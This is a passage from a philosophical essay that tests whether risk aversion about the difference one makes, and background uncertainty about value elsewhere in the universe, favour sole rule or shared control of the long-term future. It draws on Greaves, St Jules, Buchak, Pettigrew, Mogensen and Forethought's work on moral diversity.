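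Greaves and colleagues accept the idea of "doing nothing" for the sake of argument, and point out that difference-making risk aversion fails if the idea is incoherent or has no moral weight. In politics it is often unclear what doing nothing means. One official might prevent a takeover by signing an order, and another by declining to sign one. The resulting futures could be identical, but the official who signs would treat sole rule as the default, while the one who declines would treat shared control as the default.

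Comparing C and P without a baseline doesn't help. Moving from P to C scores −15 and moving from C to P scores −35, so the agent would refuse both moves. Greaves and colleagues observe that such purely pairwise comparisons also lead to cycles.

In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) objects that a fixed default resembles a moral distinction between acting and failing to act, which consequentialists usually reject, and that it can discourage people from persuading others to be more careful. Suppose a founder is about to hand power to a sole ruler, and her adviser is averse to risk in the difference he makes. The adviser might choose P if he were founding the state himself. But her plan is his default, so persuading her to adopt P scores −35 for him.

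St Jules also worries about actions that change the states of the world in which an outcome occurs, but not its probability. In his example, a tornado is equally likely whether or not the agent acts, but it occurs in different states. Acting therefore makes things better in one state and worse in the other, which counts against acting for an agent who is risk-averse about the difference they make. The same could happen with rulers. Suppose a reform would certainly improve the future by 37 units but would also change which person comes to power, without improving the odds of a good ruler. Replacing one randomly drawn ruler with another has a one-in-four chance of gaining 100, a one-in-four chance of losing 100, and otherwise changes nothing. With r(p) = p², the replacement alone scores −37.5, which outweighs the certain gain of 37, so the agent would reject the reform.

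Uncertainty about the default future can restore the effect that the subtraction was supposed to remove. Value in other galaxies cancels because it is the same whether or not the agent acts, but the local future that her action replaces does not. If the value of that future is independent of the options, it acts as background noise. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth anything between −150 and 100. C then scores about 24.7, P about 23.3 and doing nothing 0, so she chooses C. The range has to be more than about 210 units wide for her to do so. With a default between 0 and 100, she still ranks P above C, although she would rather leave the default in place. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe therefore never changes how an agent who is risk-averse about the difference she makes ranks C and P, but enough uncertainty about what would otherwise happen here can.

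### Repairing the baseline

*Better difference-making views* proposes several ways to avoid giving inaction a special status. St Jules mainly uses concave utility functions to present them, but expects them to work with other models of risk aversion. The table applies some of them to C and P with r(p) = p², counting extinction as a third option worth 0.

| Way of measuring the difference | Score of C | Score of P | Better of the two |
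|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each option with extinction in both directions | 100 | 80 | C |
| Compare each option with one picked at random | −4.4 | −8.3 | C |
| Use every option as the default in turn and add the scores | 10 | 5 | C |
| Use the option with the highest expected value as the default | 0 | −35 | C |
| Use the option with the lowest expected value as the default | 25 | 40 | P |

The agent compares an option with extinction in both directions by scoring the move from extinction to the option and subtracting the score of the opposite move. This gives 25 − (−75) = 100 for C and 40 − (−40) = 80 for P. These results are exactly twice the options' expected values, so with this risk function the repair removes her caution entirely.

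When she uses every option as the default, C gets 25 against extinction, −15 against P and 0 against itself, for a total of 10. P gets 40, −35 and 0, for a total of 5. C leads because accepting the risk of a bad ruler when C is the default counts as a much bigger loss than giving up the chance of a good one when P is the default. But the result depends on how she counts the options. If she lists two ways of letting humanity die out, P wins by 45 to 35. St Jules acknowledges that several of his repairs have this weakness. He also suggests a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is at least as good against every default and better against some. That rule permits both C and P.

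Another repair gives diminishing weight to losses as well as gains. With an S-shaped function such as the arctangent, a gain and a loss of equal size cancel at equal odds. If shared control (P) is the default, sole rule (C) has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, and the larger gain always outweighs the smaller loss. If C is the default, moving to P has an even chance of losing 60 or gaining 40, so it is worse. C is therefore better against either default, however sharply the function bends. P can be better only if extinction is the default and the function levels off early, which for arctan(v/K) means that K is below about 89.

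Under St Jules's "statewise sorting", the agent ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile, so it doesn't matter which outcome occurs in which state. This also ensures that she never chooses a dominated option. But if she sorts the total value of the world, the background affects her choice again. With a Laplace background of scale 150 and extinction as the default, P improves on the default by 40 at every percentile and C by between about 42 and 58, so she must choose C.

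She can avoid that if, before sorting, she leaves out everyone she can't affect. P then wins by 40 to 25 if extinction is the default, but C still wins if sole rule is the default. She may also again choose an option that is dominated in total value. None of these repairs manages to avoid dominated options, treat the default neutrally and reliably favour P all at once.

### Reasons to care about making a difference

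People who understand these problems often still feel drawn to the safe contribution. Greaves and colleagues suspect that such people want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, whereas a donor whose money turns out to change nothing may feel that her sacrifice was wasted. Greaves and colleagues doubt that the wish for meaning justifies preferring the safe contribution if the donor looks for meaning in benevolence, because a truly benevolent life would then seem more meaningful than what they call a "semi-egoistic halfway house". Wanting a meaningful life is an especially weak justification for a choice about how everyone else will be governed.

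A defender might instead treat difference-making as a practical strategy. People usually know much more about the effects of their actions than about the total value of the universe, just as parents know more about their own children than about strangers, so everyone might do more good by concentrating on effects they can estimate. But an agent can see that C dominates P without knowing how much value exists elsewhere, as long as she is uncertain enough about it. Her ignorance therefore counts in favour of C.

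She could limit the strategy to cases where it doesn't lead her to a dominated option, but to identify those cases reliably she has to consider the background distribution, which the strategy was meant to let her ignore. Suppose the background is independent of both options, and she checks only that her option's worst local payoff is better than the alternative's. P passes this test, since its worst local payoff is 40 and C's is 0. The test is reliable if the background has a lower limit, but with thick enough tails C can dominate P anyway.

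Perhaps making a difference is valuable in itself. Many people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than an equally reckless drunk driver who gets home safely. They may also give someone more credit for bringing about good than for only making it more likely. If actual contributions matter in this way, it is reasonable to want to be sure of making one.

This defence can even be consistent with a form of dominance. Suppose an agent values both the total and the significance of her own contribution, and that significance grows with the square root of the difference she makes, scaled so that a difference of 100 has a significance of 100. A difference of 40 then has a significance of about 63, while C has an average significance of 50. If she gives significance a weight of w, the average strength of her reasons is 40 + 63w for P and 50 + 50w for C. P's average is higher if w is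 above about 0.76, and with a wide enough background P then dominates C in the total strength of her reasons.

That is an enormous weight for one person's contribution. If a good ruler creates a future worth 100, the agent must value her own part in it at about 76 more, or about three quarters of the value of the whole long-term future. According to Tarsney, only the most extreme deontological views would give ordinary non-consequentialist considerations a weight anywhere near the value of a billion lives, which is far less than the agent's contribution would have to count for here.

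Some people think instead that improvement itself is valuable. A life that begins in misery and ends happily can seem better than one with the same total happiness in the reverse order. But if it is good that things get better, it is good wherever that happens and whoever causes it. Improvements on distant planets would then count toward the total as part of the background.

### Who makes the difference?

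Caring about a contribution seems less vain if a community makes it. A choice about the long-term future could count as the act of one person, a state or all of humanity, and difference-making risk aversion has different implications for each.

One person rarely decides who governs. Suppose that a bad sole ruler will certainly take power unless a campaign secures P instead, and that one supporter's work raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million. Her expected contribution is 40 millionths of a unit. But r(p) = p² squares the probability, so she values her contribution at a millionth of that. Greaves and colleagues find the same pattern among donors who accept that preventing human extinction has the higher expected value but prefer to fund global health, where they are more likely to achieve something. Someone who is averse to risk about the difference she makes would therefore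 probably not work on the control of the future.

A state can choose its own form of government, but perhaps not the world's. Suppose that each of 100 states shapes a hundredth of the long-term future, and that their contributions add up. If every state avoids risk in its own contribution, each chooses P and the total is 40. If every state instead has a sole ruler, and the rulers' qualities are independent, the total averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. An agent with r(p) = p² choosing for humanity would value that at about 47. A hundred independent autocrats are a kind of shared control for this purpose, since many people with different values shape the future. Caution on behalf of humanity thus supports diversity among states but doesn't require power-sharing within each one.

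If humanity as a whole is the agent, the choice between C and P covers everything at stake. Humanity has no obvious default form of government, so a future without humans is a natural baseline, and P comes out ahead by 40 to 25. This version is the most favourable to shared control. It doesn't depend on anyone's wish for personal significance. It also avoids strong collective defeat among human beings because, as Greaves and colleagues note, a group whose members are averse to risk in the difference they make together can't suffer such defeat within the group.

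They then ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo rather than everyone, and suspect that this question leads back to ordinary benevolence. The same question arises for humanity. If the group includes all 10,000 civilisations, the joint difference is larger and far more predictable under universal C. P wins only if the group includes all of humanity but almost no one else.

One might draw the boundary around those who can decide together, which for now excludes any other civilisations. But if the group grew whenever humanity met a civilisation facing the same choice, an agent with r(p) = p² would favour shared control in every member civilisation until the group included seven others, and sole rule in each after that.

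## Which reasons for shared control survive?

Suppose an agent cares about the total value of the world, and her uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide and thick-tailed enough for C to dominate P. She can still say that sole rule is riskier, but she can't conclude from this that it is worse. Her other reasons for preferring P are as strong as before, including any reasons to think that P is better on average or that C would wrong people.

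No published work seems to apply background uncertainty to the question of who should control the future. The closest work is on charity. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that a risk-averse donor often has good reason to split her money between charities. She grants that, by Tarsney's result, a donor whose uncertainty about background value is wide enough should give everything to the charity with the higher expected value. But she thinks splitting still makes sense for interventions large enough to outweigh that uncertainty, such as everyone's donations combined. Deciding who controls the long-term future is a far larger intervention, so a cautious agent could claim the same exception if the stakes here are large compared with her uncertainty about value elsewhere.

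### When shared control is better on average

P has the higher expected value if the probability of a good ruler under C is below 40%. Anyone who expects power to attract bad rulers may well think the probability is that low.

Suppose the chance of a good ruler is 30%, so that C is worth 30 on average. A risk-seeking agent might still prefer C. With r(p) = √p, for example, she scores C at about 55 and P at 40. But the riskiness test also applies here. With a Laplace background, P dominates C once b is above about 115, so she must choose shared control however much she likes to gamble.

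Forethought's work on moral diversity estimates that a near-best future is most likely with between 10,000 and a million powerholders, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

| Effect of adding powerholders | Where the effect levels off |
|---|---|
| Someone is more likely to hold the correct values | About a million |
| Deals to fund widely shared goods become possible | About a million |
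| Rulers have to argue with equals who disagree | 10 to 100 |
| Rare but important values gain a champion | About 10,000 |
| Someone is more likely to want to destroy everything | About 100 million |

The deals in the second row concern goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder thinks a unit of spending on some shared good is worth a thousandth as much as a unit spent on her favourite project. She would never fund the shared good alone. But if N people each agree to contribute one unit, each benefits from all N units, so the deal is worthwhile for each of them once N is above 1,000. Forethought guesses that the ratio between the two values is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one in a million and one. On that assumption, 1,000 powerholders have an even chance of finding the deal worthwhile, a million are almost certain to, and a sole ruler almost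 never will.

Adding people can also break up a deal. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each value national glory at 80% of their favourite good, and "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 11%. All ten gain by funding hedonium together, because each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, compared with 1 from funding their favourite good alone. Forethought says that 20 people, two from each nation, would fund national glory instead, but on these figures each would get 2.2 from hedonium and only 1.6 from national glory. A single newcomer could break up the original deal, though. She and her compatriot would each get 1.6 from national glory and 1.21 from hedonium, so they would leave. The other nine would then get only 0.99 from hedonium, so they would go back to funding their favourite goods.

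Bargaining can make shared control better on average as well as safer. Suppose a quarter of people have good values, and the future is worth 100 times the square root of those people's share of power, because even a small share lets them bargain for resources that nobody else wants. A sole ruler picked at random has a one-in-four chance of having good values, so sole rule is worth 25 on average. If everyone shares power equally, the future is worth 50. The square root describes how power produces value, not anyone's attitude to risk, so the advantage remains however uncertain we are about value elsewhere in the universe.

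On this view, the stipulated value of P is pessimistic. If half of all people had good values, and the value of the future were proportional to their share of power, a compromise would be worth 50, the same as C. Setting P at 40 means assuming that bargaining wastes a fifth of that value, perhaps through conflict or threats.

Shared control may also be better at correcting mistakes. Forethought worries that a sole ruler would be surrounded by yes-men, whereas rulers who disagree can challenge one another. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that some distributions of power and values may become effectively permanent within our lifetimes, which would make early mistakes very hard to undo. Suppose that P leads to a future worth 40, or 100 if the parties later discover better values. P then has a higher expected value than C if the chance of this discovery is above one in six. But sole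 rulers can improve too, and if a bad ruler had a one-in-five chance of becoming a good one, C's expected value would rise from 50 to 60.

The last row of the table counts against sharing power very widely. If a single actor could destroy everything, Forethought's estimate of the best number of powerholders would fall to about 10,000, though it considers such a power rather unlikely. It also warns that all its figures depend heavily on guesses, and that people who seize power together are probably much more alike than people picked at random, so ten plotters from the same company may be little more diverse than one plotter alone.

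Once these gains level off, adding powerholders makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. If an agent is uncertain enough about value elsewhere in the universe, extra predictability can help her choose between options that are equally good on average, but it can't justify giving up much expected value. She therefore has a much stronger case for moving from one ruler to a million than from a million to eight billion, unless she also cares about fairness.

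### How much could fairness and legitimacy weigh?

Forethought leaves unfairness and illegitimacy out of its models, but expects them to count in favour of spreading power more widely. One way to include them is to lower the local payoff of C. Suppose seizing power is a wrong that counts for w units however the ruler turns out. C then yields either 100 − w or −w, and P is better on average if w is above 10.

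Ten units is a tenth of the value of the best future. If that future is worth 10⁵² lives, the wrong has to be as bad as losing 10⁵¹ lives, or about 10⁴¹ lives for each person alive today. Hardly anyone thinks taking away a person's vote is that bad.

The wrong could be far greater if it continued for as long as the regime did. Everyone who lived under a sole ruler, even a good one, would lack a say in how they were governed, so the number of people wronged would grow with the stakes. If lacking a say makes each life under a good ruler more than 20% less valuable, P is better on average. That figure isn't absurd, though many people would find it too high. But the same complaint could apply to P, since dividing power among 10,000 people would still exclude almost everyone.

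Other people treat rights as limits on what they may do. Someone might refuse to join a coup even if she expected it to improve the future, just as a surgeon may refuse to kill one patient to save five. She isn't choosing by total value, so dominance on that measure doesn't settle the matter for her. But these limits restrict how people may gain power and do little to determine who should have it. They wouldn't rule out a sole ruler whom everyone had freely chosen. Many people who accept such limits also think that a large enough benefit can override them. If so, the stakes here would probably be large enough.

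### Must we respect other people's caution?

So far the agent has relied on her own attitude to risk. But a choice about the long-term future mostly affects other people, and some philosophers think she should defer to their attitudes.

Buchak holds that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. In the working-paper version of *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) recounts her example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or we know that the acquaintance would accept the risk. Since we don't know future people's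 attitudes to risk, she concludes that we should be very cautious in choices that mainly affect them.

Buchak suggests a rough limit on reasonable caution, which is to give the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half. An agent at that limit scores C at about 17, so she would choose P if there were no background.

Pettigrew supports a weaker principle with a story about eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad falling would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. The leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, although the majority would go on. He proposes averaging the risk functions of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious.

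He doesn't give the most cautious person a veto. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would refuse the risk. He also limits the principle to choices that could harm someone. You may choose a trip to Bucharest that will be at least good over a trip to Budapest that will reliably be very good, even if your companion is risk-averse. This limit weakens the case for P if the bad outcome under C is an empty future, which harms at most the people alive when it begins.

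The dominance result applies to both principles. An average of risk functions is itself a risk function, and if C dominates P, no risk function scores P higher. Deferring to others may make the agent more cautious, but she still applies that caution to the total value of the world. If her risk function is a power of p, Buchak's limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. With a Laplace background, she would switch to C at a scale between 53 and 87, well before C dominates.

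The agent can avoid the result by applying each person's caution to that person's own welfare. Mogensen illustrates the difference with Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. The toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, but each person values it at only 2.75, so both would rather have the certain 5.

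This approach makes distant galaxies irrelevant to the choice between C and P. Suppose that everyone alive today will have a welfare of 40 under P, and either 100 or 0 under C. Each person with r(p) = p² prefers P, and events in other galaxies don't change that, because they aren't part of anyone's welfare here.

In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) argues that only this second approach respects people's attitudes to risk, and that a consequentialist can't accept it. He describes two gambles affecting Afryea and Beom-seok. The gambles always produce the same pair of welfare levels but differ in who gets which level. Both people prefer the second gamble. Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is should be indifferent, since swapping the two people's welfare levels makes the outcome no better or worse. Choosing the second gamble because both people want it therefore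 requires some other moral reason, such as respect for persons.

Pettigrew replies that our choice of risk function is all we need to justify to the people affected, because morality may already determine which probabilities and values we should use. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. If you gave them the gamble they both liked less, you could not defend your choice by saying that you had used their shared risk function to evaluate total welfare, since every risk function ranks the two gambles' totals equally.

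Mogensen's own approach is hard to apply to people who might never exist. Someone who exists in only some outcomes of a gamble has no welfare level in the others, so she has no risk-weighted score for the gamble. We could say that people who don't exist have a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds that as hard to believe as the claim that logic has a temperature.

Another option is to score each possible population separately and then combine the results. Mogensen compares two gambles that differ only in whether a third person, Csaba, gets a life worth living in one of three equally likely states. Adding Csaba makes the population in that state the same as in another state, so the method has to evaluate the two states together, and its caution then counts twice. This lowers the score from about 6.7 to about 4.6, even though nobody is worse off.

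Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the dominance result, but it would leave out almost everyone in the long-term future, covering only about eight billion of a possible 10⁵² lives. Pettigrew's approach includes future people, but the dominance result still applies to it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) disputes that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, and argues that the case for doing so is especially weak for future people, because our choices affect who those people will be.

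### A sole ruler who prevents catastrophe

Caution can also be a reason to concentrate control, because many independent powers could eventually destroy everything. Suppose shared control has a 90% chance of a future worth 60 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, while a vigilant sole ruler would guarantee a future worth 50. Shared control is better on average, at 54, but an agent with r(p) = p² values it at 48.6 and chooses the ruler.

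A wide background undermines this argument too. With a Laplace distribution, shared control dominates once b is above about 54, which is less than the value of the future it would probably produce. To avoid this result, the ruler's defender has to claim that the chance of catastrophe is above one in six. Sole rule would then have the higher expected value, and a wide enough background would favour it. If the catastrophe were much less likely but far worse, dominance would require a much wider background.

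Buchak compares three programmes that each add about one unit of expected value. One makes a terrible event less likely, another slightly improves the ordinary course of events, and a third makes a wonderful event more likely. A risk-averse agent ranks them in that order. Because the three are equally good on average, independent background value can weaken these preferences but not reverse them. A defender of sole rule could therefore appeal to caution if preventing catastrophe in this way did not lower expected value.

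### Does caution recommend extinction?

Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse longtermists should hasten human extinction also depends on applying risk aversion to total value. His model has four possible futures, and the long ones contain ten billion people at any time for a billion years. He measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability if we do nothing |
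|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation can raise or lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion units of expected value, but the moderately risk-averse agent, with r(p) = p^1.5, would still rather raise it. Pettigrew finds that this preference holds for any initial probability of extinction. With a slightly higher exponent of 1.6, it holds even if art, science and other achievements make the happy future eight times as valuable.

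He doesn't test what happens when value exists elsewhere. Whenever a donation prevents extinction, a happy future is 100 times as likely to follow as a miserable one. As with the Basic Gamble, preventing extinction therefore dominates unless the background is more than 100 times as likely to fall within 10¹⁹ units above some level of value as within 10¹⁹ units below it. With a Laplace background, preventing extinction always dominates if b is above about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or roughly a fifth of the value of the long happy future.

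Pettigrew's moderately risk-averse agent changes her mind at a much smaller b. By a rough calculation, she prefers to prevent extinction once b exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁶, which is less than half a percent of the value of the happy future. The odds in his model favour the good outcome so strongly that the background weakens his argument far more easily than it weakens the case for P.

The possibility that we are alone also makes less difference in Pettigrew's model than in the choice between C and P. In that choice, a chance of about 1.7% that nothing exists elsewhere is enough to prevent dominance at every width. In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction can still dominate if that chance is 90%, provided b is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in the remaining cases. Pettigrew also argues that even risk-neutral people should hasten extinction, because they should defer to the more cautious people their choice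 affects. That argument fails too if preventing extinction dominates, since every average of risk functions then favours preventing extinction.

Pettigrew's argument is much stronger for an agent who counts only human welfare, as he assumes in his model. All past human lives add far too little uncertainty to change her ranking. Pettigrew says that including animals and artificial minds would probably not help the longtermist, because it would increase possible suffering along with possible happiness. But an agent who includes them has little reason to ignore similar minds on other planets, and her uncertainty about those minds could reverse the ranking.

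### Unknown probabilities

The agent may lack the precise probabilities that Tarsney's theorems require, and think only that the chance of a good ruler is between 30% and 70%. C's expected value is then between 30 and 70, while P is still worth 40.

Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, from dislike of risk. She illustrates it with the α-maximin rule, which gives weight α to an option's highest possible expected value and weight 1 − α to its lowest. If α is 0.25, C scores 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40, the same as P. An agent who is more averse to ambiguity chooses P.

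A wide background doesn't remove this preference. If the background has a known probability distribution with a finite average, it adds the same amount to both scores. With a wide enough Laplace background, C dominates P if the chance of a good ruler is 70%, and P dominates C if it is 30%. The agent doesn't know which figure is right, so she can't use dominance to choose between them.

She still needs separate arguments for this attitude and for the figures. If every probability she takes seriously is above 40%, C always has the higher expected value, and even extreme ambiguity aversion doesn't favour P. She also has to show that the results of shared control are easier to predict. For example, if P might be worth anything from 25 to 55 on average, an agent with an α of 0.25 scores it at 32.5 and chooses C.

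Unknown probabilities elsewhere can matter too. Suppose the background's average could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. If that average is unrelated to the chance of a good ruler, it changes both scores equally, and the agent with an α of 0.25 remains indifferent between C and P. But if good rulers are more likely here exactly when the background's average is lower, C acts as insurance against a low average and scores 20 more than P. Buchak similarly argues that an ambiguity-averse donor has reason to split her money between two charities if one's prospects are good when the other's are poor.
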